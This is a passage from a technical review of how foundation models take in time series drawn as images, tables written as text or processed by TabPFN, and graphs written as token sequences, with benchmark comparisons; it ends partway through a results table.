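5. Resize and mask. For L past readings and H future ones, the number of visible patch columns is n = ⌊0.4 × 14 × L / (L + H)⌋, which is 5 here. Interpolation resizes the grid to 224 by 80 pixels to fill those five columns, and a mask covers the other nine.
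6. Fill in and unfold. The model completes the picture. Undoing the resizing and normalisation, then reading down each column in turn, gives the forecast.

The factor of 0.4 in step 5 leaves 64% of the patches masked, which is close to the 75% in training. Without it, the mask would cover only one of the 14 columns of patches. The model therefore fills in much more than the forecast needs. It produces 144 columns of pixels, each covering a day and a half, and the four-day forecast uses fewer than three of them.

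Folding also changes what a patch contains. In the usual encoding of a time series, a patch of 16 hourly readings covers 16 consecutive hours. In the folded image, a patch covers about 1.7 hours of the day on 24 successive days. Vertical neighbours are consecutive hours, and horizontal neighbours are the same hour on successive days. Both kinds of neighbours tend to have similar values, as adjacent pixels in a photograph do, and forecasting becomes extending horizontal bands to the right.

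### What the photographs contribute

On six standard datasets, VisionTS had an average squared error of 0.309 without any training on time series. Moirai, a family of transformers pretrained on 27 billion time-series readings, scored 0.327, 0.310 and 0.329 in its small, base and large versions. VisionTS beat the base version on three of the datasets and lost on the other three, including electricity and weather. Time-LLM and GPT4TS, which use language models, did worse than VisionTS on average even after training on a tenth of each dataset. Chen and colleagues did use some target data to tune VisionTS, choosing the period and history length (1,728 to 4,032 readings) for each dataset on its validation portion.

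Both the fold and the image model matter. On the four ETT datasets, setting the period to 1 raised the average error from 0.344 to 0.559, worse than the 0.482 from repeating the last period. The fold alone doesn't explain the result, because averaging all the past periods still gave an error of 0.463.

Chen and colleagues ran the controls that Tan and colleagues had used on language-model forecasters and got a different result. Removing the image model, replacing it with a single layer, or giving it random weights each made the forecasts worse.

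### More training and more folds

VisionTS forecasts each variable separately and gives one value per time step, with no range around it. *VISIONTS++* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits and trains the image model further on an archive of 231 billion time-series readings. It draws each variable as a small picture in one randomly chosen colour channel and stacks the pictures vertically. Neighbouring pictures never share a channel, so colour marks the boundaries. Replacing the stack with separate grey pictures raised the squared error by 10% to 24%, depending on the dataset.

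For the ranges, they gave the model nine output layers, each of which completes the picture for a different quantile from 10% to 90%. If y is the actual value and ŷ the forecast, the loss for quantile q is

loss = max( q (y − ŷ), (q − 1)(y − ŷ) )

For q = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 when a forecast is one unit too low and 0.1 when it is one unit too high. Training therefore raises that layer's output until the actual value falls below it about 90% of the time.

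The larger of their two models lowered the average squared error on the six datasets from 0.309 to 0.289, although its error on ETTh1 rose slightly. In a more informative test, they trained the smaller model on the same archive from random weights and evaluated it on Monash, a collection of 29 datasets where repeating the last value gives an error of 1. The model that started from photographs scored 0.553, and the one that started from random weights scored 0.733. Moirai, trained from scratch on the same archive with an architecture designed for series, scored between 0.576 and 0.657. The original VisionTS, which was not trained on series, scored 0.729. So the image architecture is not an especially good forecaster by itself, and training on photographs alone gave about the same error as 100,000 steps of training on series alone. Longer training might have narrowed the gap between starting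 from photographs and starting from random weights.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KALEIDO*, returned to the original image model and changed the drawing instead. KALEIDO detects the main periods of a series and draws it in several ways, with a whole period or half a period in each row of the picture and the history squeezed into more or less space. (It draws periods as rows where VisionTS uses columns.) The image model completes every picture, and the final forecast for time step t is

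ŷ(t) = 0.75 Σ w_k(t) ŷ_k(t) + 0.25 ŷ_0(t)

where ŷ_k is the forecast from drawing k and ŷ_0 the forecast from VisionTS's default drawing. The weights w_k add up to one and change linearly over the forecast, so that one drawing can count for more at the start and another at the end. Shi and colleagues fit the weights on validation data. The fixed quarter for the default drawing limits the damage when the test period behaves differently.

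With the image model frozen, KALEIDO cut squared error by 6.6% on average against the published zero-shot results of VisionTS. Training the layer norms, 0.05% of the model's weights, brought the reduction to 13%, but that figure compares a trained model with a zero-shot one. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned VisionTS on each dataset, its average error was 0.285, and KALEIDO's 0.275 is only 3.5% lower. The frozen version is arguably more interesting because its average error of 0.291 equals that of the smaller VisionTS++ model, which was trained on 231 billion readings, although KALEIDO had the advantage of mixing weights fitted to each dataset.

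### Against forecasters trained on series

The table gives a broader comparison on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, where the seasonal baseline scores 1 and lower is better. Shi and colleagues compiled the results. "Leakage" marks models they flag because the training data may overlap with the benchmark.

| Forecaster | Trained on | Point forecast | Whole range | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2 | Many series | 0.758 | 0.550 | Flagged |
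| Chronos-Bolt, base | Many series | 0.808 | 0.574 | Flagged |
| KALEIDO, layer norms trained | Photographs, then each dataset | 0.832 | 0.634 | No |
| PatchTST | Each dataset | 0.849 | 0.587 | No |
| VisionTS, leaderboard entry | Photographs | 0.863 | 0.755 | No |
| KALEIDO, frozen | Photographs | 0.879 | 0.671 | No |
| VisionTS, rerun | Photographs | 0.899 | 0.786 | No |
| Moirai, base | Many series | 0.901 | 0.610 | No |

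The strongest forecasters trained on time series are still ahead of KALEIDO. TimesFM-2's point error is 9% lower than KALEIDO's, though its flag makes it uncertain how much of that lead is real. KALEIDO has the best point forecasts among the models without a flag.

Shi and colleagues report that KALEIDO improves on their own rerun of VisionTS by 7.4% on point forecasts and 19.3% on forecasts of the full range of outcomes. Against VisionTS's leaderboard entry, the gains are about 3.6% and 16%, and the frozen version of KALEIDO is slightly worse than VisionTS on point forecasts. The comparison omits VisionTS++, which in August 2025 ranked first on GIFT-Eval among models without leakage, on a ranking that combined the two measures.

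### Why the transfer works

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SVTIME*, found three regularities in how the masked autoencoder produces its forecasts. The values it fills in at a given point in the period vary smoothly from one period to the next. How smoothly they vary can differ between rows of patches, which correspond to different parts of the period. The model's attention concentrates on the most recent history for the first forecast period and spreads more evenly over the whole past for later periods.

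They then built these regularities into a small model that contains no image network. It cuts each period into segments and predicts a future segment as a weighted sum of the same segment in past periods:

x̂(k, j) = Σ w(k, j, n) x(k, n)

where k is the segment, j the future period and n runs over the past periods. With 21 past days of hourly data, six-hour segments and a four-day forecast, this takes 4 × 4 × 21 = 336 weights. A separate linear layer, which is much larger, handles the trend. An even smaller version replaces the free weights with a formula that reproduces the attention pattern,

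w(j, n) ∝ exp( α (n − N) / (1 + β (j − 1)) )

where N is the number of past periods and the model computes α and β from the series. For the next period (j = 1), the weights fall off quickly with age, and for distant periods they become nearly equal.

SVTime has about 0.2% as many parameters as VisionTS. In the comparison by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, it had 3% lower error than a fine-tuned VisionTS on electricity and 2% lower on traffic. The published results for the fine-tuned VisionTS, which use different lengths of history, have lower error than SVTime on six of the seven datasets that the two papers share, though only slightly lower on electricity. SVTime has slightly lower error on traffic, at 0.378 against 0.380. A few rules about periods can therefore capture much of what the image model contributes to forecasting. The image weights have the advantage that they can apply such rules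 without first being fitted to the series.

### Where the fold breaks down

The method should struggle when a series has no clear period. With a period of 1, the grid has a single row, which looks like a barcode when stretched to the full height of the picture. Chen and colleagues used this setting for five of the Monash datasets. VisionTS beat repeating the last value on three of them, including COVID deaths and economic indicators, but lost on the other two. On one of those two, daily series from a forecasting competition, its error was 216, compared with 181 for repeating the last value. KALEIDO's detector found no period in 20 of the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks and fell back on the calendar, for instance assuming a yearly cycle in monthly data.

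Researchers disagree about how well image models forecast trends. Chen and colleagues show examples in which VisionTS continues a trend that Moirai misses. Shen, Zhao and colleagues argue that image models favour periodic patterns and can overlook the trend. Their evidence comes mostly from the small model, whose error on solar power data rose from 0.213 to 0.418 without the part that handles the trend. This shows what a purely periodic forecaster misses, but it is less direct evidence about the image model.

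A time series with many variables is hard to draw as one image because the image has a fixed size. VisionTS++ divides 224 rows of pixels among the variables, so the seven variables of an ETT dataset get 32 rows each, or two patches. The 21 variables of the weather dataset would get 10 rows each, which is less than one patch, so neighbouring variables would share patches.

On GIFT-Eval, image-based forecasters do worst at predicting ranges of likely values. VisionTS predicts only a single value, so it scores much worse over the whole range than forecasters such as Moirai, whose point forecasts are no better. KALEIDO bases its range on how much the forecasts from its different drawings differ, which helps, but PatchTST and Moirai still score better.

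The fold is also designed by hand, and it assumes that the series repeats with a period that is known or can be detected. Other drawing choices affect accuracy too. Replacing smooth interpolation with a cruder kind raised the average error of VisionTS on the ETT datasets from 0.344 to 0.373. Drawing periods as rows instead of columns changed the error on individual GIFT-Eval tasks by up to 17% in either direction, although the changes almost cancelled out overall.

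Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ICI-Time*, argue that folding a series into an image loses its shape, so they draw it as an area chart instead. They place a completed example chart above the chart to be continued, have an unmodified image model fill in the missing part, and read the forecast off the top edge of the area it draws. For 96-step forecasts, the squared error was lower than that of VisionTS on ETTm2 (0.198 against 0.228) but higher on ETTh1 (0.812 against 0.353). The drawing is not the only difference between the methods, because the *ICI-Time* charts showed the model only 96 past readings.

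Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal-Visual Semantic Alignment*, object that folded series are "pseudo-images" unlike anything in ImageNet, which limits what an image model can transfer to them. They train a system that converts series into realistic landscapes, has an image model extend the scenery and converts the result back into a series. The VisionTS results show that image models can transfer to series despite the mismatch. Still, the mismatch appears to be real, since further training on series and better drawings each lowered the average error by about 6%.

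## Tables written as text, and other data written as tables

Drawing a time series as a picture lets a model trained on photographs forecast it. Similarly, writing a table as text lets a language model process it without new layers, because the text uses the model's existing vocabulary.

### A row as a sentence

The row from earlier has an age of 41, the city Leeds and an income of 32,500. To predict whether this person owns a car, *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) would write the row as "The age is 41. The city is Leeds. The income is 32,500." and add a question such as "Does this person own a car? Yes or no?" The prediction is the probability that the language model gives to "Yes", divided by the combined probability of the two answers. *LIFT* (Dinh, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) writes each row as one sentence, for example a list of an iris's petal and sepal measurements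 that ends with the name of the species. It then fine-tunes GPT-3 and GPT-J on these sentences with the ordinary next-token objective. When the target is a number, it converts the generated digits back into a numerical value.

Writing a table as text helps mainly because a language model can use the meaning of the column names. Its training text covers education and pay, so it can make a sensible guess about a person's income before it has seen any labelled rows. Hegselmann and colleagues compared T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters, with the first version of TabPFN and with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. The table gives the results on two datasets as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

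| Dataset | Model | No examples | 4 | 32 | 256 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | T0 with text | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| California housing | T0 with text | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| | TabPFN | – | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

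On the income data, XGBoost needed 128 labelled examples to match what T0 achieved with none. T0 seems to have relied on general knowledge, although memorised rows could in principle explain the result. Hegselmann and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to T0's guesses and found that capital gains and higher degrees mattered most. The top five features were all among the top seven for a model trained on the real labels. On the housing data, which are purely numerical, the text model fell behind after a handful of examples.

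Shuffling the column names, so that each value appeared under the wrong heading, hurt T0 only when it had 16 examples or fewer. Dinh and colleagues tried the same test on fine-tuned GPT-3. On a table of vehicle measurements, accuracy was 75.3% with the correct names and about 70% with shuffled names. But on another dataset the names made no difference, and the results varied by several points between runs.

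Writing a table as text also loses information, such as numeric distance. The usual table encoding places 9.99 and 10.01 close together, but as text they are two different strings of digits. The training objective also ignores distance, since it scores the tokens and not how far a wrong number is from the right one. Dinh and colleagues blame this for their models' failure to match the strongest baselines when fitting mathematical functions.

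A sentence must also list the columns in some order, though every order is equally correct. The choice may have little effect in practice. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to embed tables, and its average accuracy of 81.0% changed by only about 0.2 points across five column orders.

The length of the text is the more serious problem. T0 accepts 1,024 tokens, about 400 words, so Hegselmann and colleagues left out public tables with more than 30 columns. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) introduced Tabula-8B, a version of the language model Llama 3 fine-tuned on tables. It takes labelled rows as part of its prompt. Several test tables did not fit in the prompt with 32 of these rows, and one, of Airbnb listings in Melbourne, did not fit with four.

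### Why wide tables defeat a language model

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tried to find out which of these losses matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model, the labelled and unlabelled rows of a dataset as CSV files in a single message and asked for the missing labels. They allowed no tools, because a model that can run code could fit an ordinary classifier. The headings were only column numbers, so the model could not use column names to infer what the data meant.

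Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 17 classic datasets of 150 to 1,372 rows and two synthetic ones. The classic datasets might have been in Claude's training data, so they tested for this by withholding every row of one class from the examples and then asking for the labels of those rows. A method that learns only from the examples must score zero, because the missing label never appears in them. All eight simple baselines scored zero, but Claude recovered almost all of the withheld labels in the breast cancer and iris datasets and many of those in two others. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped those four datasets, along with four on which no baseline beat guessing.

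On the remaining 11 datasets, Garnelo and Czarnecki used a score where 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best baseline. The baselines included logistic regression, several tree methods and nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar rows. Claude averaged about 0.42. They then tested five possible causes by changing the data.

- **Overlapping classes.** They moved one class away from the other until the two no longer overlapped. Every baseline then succeeded, while Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.
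- **The CSV format.** They added the answer as an extra column among up to 60 others. Claude found and copied it almost every time.
- **Long numbers.** Rounding to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference.
- **Too many questions at once.** Asking for a half or a quarter of the labels per message left the score at about 0.41.
- **The number of columns.** This was the only change that had a decisive effect.

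For the last test they used random projection, which multiplies each row x of D numbers by a random matrix R with D rows and d columns:

x′ = xR

The new row has d numbers, each a random mixture of all the old ones. Varying d changes the width of the table while keeping much of its information. As d grew, the baselines stayed level or improved, but Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per column, and from about 16 columns it was no better than guessing on most datasets. The cleanest version of the test took 20 synthetic tasks with two columns and widened them to as many as 64. Every added column was a mixture of the original two and so added no information, yet Claude's accuracy fell quickly while the baselines' did not.

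That is a causal account of when the failure happens, but it doesn't explain how. With two columns, Claude behaved much like a distance-based method. A Gaussian process, which gives nearby points similar labels, matched 91.6% of its predictions. On the wider tables, none of 252 classical models matched more than 64.8%. Replacing a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common class, to imitate a learner that increasingly guesses, raised agreement by at most 0.64 points. Claude's own explanations were little help, because in 14 of the 20 two-column tasks the rule it described did not match the data.

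The tests also rule out fewer problems with the text encoding than Garnelo and Czarnecki suggest. Copying one column shows that the model can find a value in a CSV file, but this is easier than combining thirty values from each of several hundred rows. Rounding shortens the numbers but leaves them as digits. Each reply was limited to 60 seconds, which left little time to work out distances in writing. The study rules out some simple objections to text, but it did not test the same model on the same table in another encoding.

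### How TabPFN and TabICL take in a table

Like Claude in these tests, TabPFN and its rival TabICL predict from labelled rows supplied as context. They differ from Claude in how the table enters the model and in what the model was trained on. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, on the May 2026 version, describes a design adapted from TabICL. The design works as follows for a table that lists people and whether each owns a car ("yes" or "no").

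1. Turn cells into vectors. The model groups each column with two of its neighbours and multiplies each group of three values by a learned matrix. A marker shows which cells are empty, and the labelled rows also receive a vector for their label.
2. Compare within columns. Attention runs down each column separately, so that an income of 32,500 is placed among the other incomes in the table. To save computation, the cells exchange information through 128 summary vectors instead of directly.
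3. Compress the rows. Attention runs across each row, and a few learned summary tokens collect what matters. Joined together, they make one vector per person, however many columns the table has.
4. Compare the rows. Labelled rows attend to one another, and unlabelled rows attend to the labelled ones.
5. Take a weighted vote. The model compares the unlabelled row's vector q with the vector k of each labelled row and averages their labels y:

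p = Σ αₙ yₙ, with αₙ = softmax(q · kₙ / √D)

where D is the length of the vectors. If three labelled people receive weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third own cars, the predicted probability of a car is 0.7. (The model averages several such votes.)

TabPFN versions 2 to 2.6 skipped the compression in step 3 and used alternating attention throughout. This keeps more detail, but comparing rows takes more computation as the number of columns grows. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a third model, Google's TabFM, which uses alternating attention first and then compresses.

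TabPFN-3 has never trained on a real table. For each practice table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects, fills the starting points with noise and computes every other variable from its causes with randomly chosen functions. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the label, and adds flaws such as those found in real data. The model learns to predict hidden labels on an endless supply of such tables, more than 8 trillion tokens in all. *Tabular Foundation Models are Strong Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) gives the aim in one line:

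p(y_test | X_test, X_train, y_train) ≈ F(X_test, X_train, y_train)

where X stands for the columns, y for the labels and F for the network. One pass through F approximates the answer that a Bayesian statistician would reach after considering every way the table might have arisen. The method of learning is itself what the model has learned, which no amount of reading ordinary text teaches directly.

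The size of table these models can handle has grown quickly. Prior Labs lists the largest table sizes at which each version gave the best known results.

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN 2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN 2.5 and 2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| | or 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | or 1,000 | 20,000 |

On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows, an untuned TabPFN-3 beat each of three tuned and ensembled tree methods in at least 80% of comparisons. It won 56% of comparisons against AutoGluon, which combined many models over four hours of tuning. It also beat trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets chosen by Prior Labs with up to a million rows. A newer version, TabPFN-3.5, has widened the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) measures how much a user would gain by switching from each model to the best one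 for every dataset. The gain was 2.1% for TabPFN-3.5, 8.0% for TabPFN-3 and 12.5% for tuned and ensembled XGBoost.

Even these models are somewhat sensitive to column order. In step 1, moving a column changes which neighbours share its group. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that reordering rows or columns also shifted TabPFN's predictions in older versions, although their alternating attention should have prevented this. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared the best and worst accuracy over 15 trials with shuffled columns. The median gap was 2.7 points for TabPFN and 1.5 for the second version of TabICL, and on the worst dataset it reached 8 points for TabPFN. A purpose-built encoding therefore reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. The text-based embeddings above were about as stable, though they were tested in a different way.

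### Where trees still keep up

Tree ensembles remain hard to beat in several conditions. Rezaee cites tests on 142 datasets in which tabular foundation models did best on small and medium tables whose test rows resembled the training rows. When the test rows came from a later period or from groups absent in training, trees and other neural networks were as good or better. Prior Labs has since added changes over time to the synthetic tables it trains on. TabPFN-3 came out ahead on the company's four large regression datasets, all split by date, but four datasets picked by the developer are weak evidence.

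*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost, another tree method, shrank as the datasets grew. Prior Labs itself warns that compressing each row to a vector may lose too much information when a table has both very many rows and very many columns, and its million-row tests used at most 200 columns.

In some fields, tree models can still do better than tabular foundation models. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost scored 0.819 on the MIMIC intensive-care records and 0.792 on the eICU ones, while TabICL scored 0.800 and 0.771. On smaller tables about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, TabICL was ahead by up to 0.02. These differences are small, so a hospital with a well-tuned tree model would gain little by replacing it.

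### Images, databases and time series as tables

Almost any data can be laid out in rows and columns, so a good table model might serve as a general one, but the layout can lose information. Flattening a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image into a table row keeps every brightness value but drops the information about which pixels are neighbours, for example that pixel 30 is beside pixel 31 and directly below pixel 2. In tests by Nakerst and colleagues on MNIST, TabPFN trailed a convolutional network most when there were only a few images per digit, as one would expect if TabPFN has to learn from examples which pixels are neighbours.

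Converting data to a table preserves its structure when that structure can be written into the columns. For example, each node in a graph can become a row, with extra columns that summarise its neighbours. Rezaee cites work in which TabPFN, given such columns, performed competitively with well-tuned graph networks.

The same method works on databases, where customers, orders and products sit in separate linked tables. A program follows the links and flattens everything relevant to a customer into one long row. Prior Labs tested a version of TabPFN-3 that uses flattened data on RelBench, a benchmark of such databases. It beat the other pretrained models, but RelGNN, a graph network trained separately for each task, still did better overall. RelGNN led clearly in classification but only slightly in regression, where TabPFN had the better average rank. However, RelGNN needs training and tuning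 for every new database, which takes orders of magnitude more computation.

Forecasting suits tables better. Each time step becomes a row, with columns for facts about the date, such as a running count and the hour of the day, and a label column for the reading. Forecasting then means filling in the labels for future dates. Shuffling the rows loses nothing because the columns record the order of the readings and any cycle that the calendar describes.

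For forecasting, Prior Labs trained a copy of TabPFN-3 further on synthetic time series and tested it on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. The scores show how much lower each model's error is than that of a forecast that repeats the last season's values.

| Model | Range forecast | Point forecast | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0.8 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1% | 30.6% | 234.6 |
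| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 1.9 |
| TabPFN 2 for time series | 39.6% | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| TabICL 2 | 30.8% | 7.0% | 64.7 |

TabPFN came second to Chronos-2, a native forecaster, and narrowly ahead of two others trained on real series. By share of head-to-head wins, it ranked fourth. It took nearly 300 times as long as Chronos-2. TabICL, another strong table model, did badly on point forecasts, so a good table model isn't necessarily a good forecaster. Still, a model trained on no real time series can match forecasters trained on millions of readings, provided the table includes the date.

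### Encoding or training

The collapse that Garnelo and Czarnecki found could come from writing tables as text or from a lack of training on tables. The LIFT experiments help to separate the two because they kept the text and added training, and they show that a model can learn from wide tables written as text. Fine-tuned GPT-3 reached 94.9% on a spam dataset with 57 columns, against 95.9% for XGBoost, and 99.0% on a table of handwritten digits with 64 columns, ahead of every baseline. Some of these public datasets may have been in GPT-3's original training data. That is much less likely for MNIST with the pixels in a random order, a table of 784 meaningless columns. Fine-tuned GPT-3 still reached 96.3% on it, against 98.1% for the best baseline.

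Fine-tuning stores what it learns in the weights, whereas Claude had to work out the rule from a single prompt, as TabPFN does. Dinh and colleagues also tested GPT-3 this way. With 14 labelled vehicles in the prompt, it was right 28.8% of the time, barely above guessing. Fine-tuning on those 14 did no better, and only fine-tuning on the full dataset raised accuracy to 70.2%. To test the effect of pretraining, they also fully trained GPT-J from random weights on the same sentences, and it did about as well as guessing or worse on all six datasets. Pretraining on text was indispensable here, unlike in the experiments with new input layers. A network that starts with random weights has to learn how to write an answer as well as how to find it, which is a lot to learn from a small table.

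Tabula-8B comes closest to a fair test, because it trained on many tables written as text and then predicted from examples in its prompt. Rezaee notes that it reportedly beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) trained the same base model on 50,000 general instructions that contained no tables. Rezaee reports that this control reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy, and that some of the test data had leaked into Tabula-8B's training set. The percentage somewhat overstates how close the control came, since guessing alone would produce some correct answers. Even so, the result gives little evidence that training on real tables taught Tabula-8B a general method of learning from them.

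TabPFN's strength, in contrast, seems to come largely from its training. Rezaee attributes its inductive bias mainly to the synthetic tables it was trained on and only secondarily to its architecture. The first version did well with a plain design that turned each row into a single vector. For small tables, the evidence therefore points more to a lack of suitable training than to a need for a special encoding.

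For large tables, the encoding matters however the model is trained. Garnelo and Czarnecki calculate that 100,000 rows of 20 numbers take about 16 million tokens as text, which exceeds the million-token limit of the Claude models of the time and would cost about $80 per attempt. TabPFN-3 compresses the same table to 100,000 row vectors before comparing them, which takes roughly 25,000 times fewer comparisons than full attention over the text. But it drops the column names that gave T0 its head start, though Prior Labs sells a version that also accepts text in the cells. Whether text would be enough for small tables is still open, because none of these studies trained a language model on anywhere near as many of TabPFN's synthetic tables, written as text.

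## Graphs written as token sequences

A graph, unlike a table, has no rows that a program can write out one by one. Without its hydrogens, acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) is a graph of four nodes, with a central carbon bonded to a second carbon, to one oxygen by a single bond and to another oxygen by a double bond. The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, as it was for ethanol, and writing the graph as a sequence also requires choosing a path through the bonds. A walk that starts at the central carbon can visit its three neighbours in six different orders.

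Node features are a separate problem, and they can differ even between collections of molecules. *Graph Tokenization for Bridging Graphs and Transformers* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 public datasets. One, on solubility, describes each atom with 65 numbers, while another, a set of small molecules called QM9, uses 16.

### Describing a graph in words

The simplest way to give a graph to a language model is to describe it in text. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) tried nine wordings on PaLM 62B, a Google language model, using random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes. One wording lists the edges as pairs of numbers. With its central carbon as node 1, acetic acid becomes "(0, 1) (1, 2) (1, 3)". Another lists each node's neighbors, as in "Node 1 is connected to nodes 0, 2, 3." Others give the nodes people's names and describe the edges as friendships or co-written papers.

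When the task was to list a node's neighbours, accuracy was 53.8% with the node-by-node wording, 19.8% with the pairs and 4.0% with the description as friendships, although all three contain the same information. Fatemi and colleagues think the node-by-node wording does best because it puts the relevant facts close together, and for this task one sentence of the prompt already gives the answer. The wording of the question mattered too. With a graph described as friendships, the smallest PaLM 2 model got 42.8% right when asked whether an edge existed and 60.8% when asked whether two people were friends.

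Some of the better scores are weak evidence that the model can reason about graphs. About 82% of the test graphs contained a cycle, and with the best wording the model scored 82.0% when asked whether a graph had one. It scored 5.9% on chains of nodes, which never contain a cycle, so it was mostly answering yes. When asked which nodes were not connected to a given node, it was right 0.5% of the time.

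Newer models do far better. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 on 24 classic graph problems, such as finding the shortest path, on graphs of 6 to 60 nodes. Each graph was written in four formats: prose, indented keywords, a matrix of ones and zeros, and a list of neighbours. GPT-4o scored between 43.7% and 47.6% depending on the format, and the reasoning model o3-mini between 87.4% and 90.2%. The gap between a model's best and worst format reached 9.2 percentage points for QwQ-32B, a mid-range reasoning model, but was only 2 to 3 points for the two strongest models.

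Matrices worked best for dense graphs, prose for sparse ones and indented keywords for trees. Giving GPT-4o all four formats at once lowered its accuracy to 40.3%. Order also matters. Xu and colleagues cite work in which shuffling the nodes and edges could move a model between strong and near-random accuracy, and another study in which fine-tuning on graph problems made models more sensitive to such changes.

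Graph size is harder to overcome than wording. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on graphs of up to 160 nodes, and most fell below 50% accuracy once a graph had more than 120. The main causes were errors in individual steps, poor memory for the graph and redundant reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 68% of problems with 31 to 50 nodes in at least one of several attempts, but only 24% of those with 121 to 160.

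The best models have since handled much larger graphs. According to *TrajLong* (2026), OpenAI's GraphWalks benchmark gives a model a long list of directed edges, and the model must find either the nodes that a search from a given starting point would reach or the nodes that point to a given node. AI Stats' *graphwalks bfs lt 128k* lists scores on the search questions for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, with GPT-5 at 78.3% in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 at 93% in March 2026. Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million on harder sets with longer prompts.

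All of these problems have a known algorithm, which a model can carry out in writing. To predict whether a molecule is toxic, a model instead has to learn the rule from examples. Guo and colleagues adapted two language-model systems, GraphGPT and LLaGA, to COIL-DEL, a set of graphs made from images that fall into 100 classes. GraphGPT reached 5.6% accuracy and LLaGA reached 12.5%, against 89.6% for Guo and colleagues' own method. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since both systems were built for graphs whose nodes come with text, and the nodes in COIL-DEL have none.

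### From a molecule to a string of tokens

Guo and colleagues write each graph as a sequence of tokens from a small dedicated vocabulary, instead of describing it in English, and train an ordinary transformer on these sequences.

1. **Count the patterns.** A pattern p is the label of a node, the label of an edge and the label of the node at the other end, such as carbon, single bond, carbon. If C(p) is the number of times p occurs in the training graphs, its frequency is F(p) = C(p) / Σ C(p′), where the sum runs over all patterns. Suppose that carbon–carbon single bonds make up 50% of the edges, carbon–oxygen single bonds 20% and carbon–oxygen double bonds 10%.
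2. **Choose a path.** Treat each edge as two one-way edges. Any connected graph then has an Eulerian circuit, a route that uses every one-way edge exactly once and returns to its start. At node u, the route takes the unused edge e* = argmax F(L(u), L(e), L(v)), where L gives the label and v is the node at the far end of e. From the central carbon, it goes to the other carbon and back, to the single-bonded oxygen and back, and finally to the double-bonded oxygen and back.
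3. **Write down the labels.** The route gives C – C – C – O – C = O = C, which is 13 symbols.
4. **Merge frequent pairs.** This is byte-pair encoding, which researchers have also tried on image tokens. A carbon followed by a single bond occurs three times in the string. If that is also the commonest pair in the training set, it becomes a new token, X, and the string shrinks to X X X O – C = O = C, or 10 symbols. The procedure repeats 2,000 times over the whole training set.
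5. **Train a transformer.** Guo and colleagues use two standard text architectures, a small one with about 15 million parameters and a larger one with about 115 million.

On ZINC, a set of drug-like molecules, merging cut the strings to about a tenth of their length. Many of the merged tokens are recognisable chemical structures, such as a benzene ring, and 41.5% of the vocabulary is fragments of four to six atoms. Attention on a sequence a tenth as long needs about a hundredth of the comparisons, but training was only about 2.5 times faster because of other overhead.

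Guo and colleagues call the string reversible, meaning that a program can recover the graph from it. This is true for acetic acid, where every bond has a different pattern, but not in general. Butane is a chain of four carbons, and isobutane is a central carbon with three others attached. Without hydrogens, both are written as C – C – C – C – C – C – C, so a model has to make the same prediction for both.

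The paper's formal definition does not rule out this problem because it requires only that the original graph be one of those that could have produced the string, which is true of any encoding. Adding the hydrogens would distinguish butane from isobutane, and richer labels make such collisions rarer. Writing a number beside each atom would eliminate them but bring back the arbitrary numbering that the method is meant to avoid.

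### Results against graph networks

Guo and colleagues compared their transformers with eight models built for graphs, rerunning all of them on the same data split. The table shows results for eight of the datasets. The first five rows are percentages, where higher is better, and the last three are prediction errors, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Best graph model | Small transformer | Large transformer |
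|---|---|---|---|
| HIV inhibition (molhiv) | 82.3 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| Peptide function | 72.6 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 88.7 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
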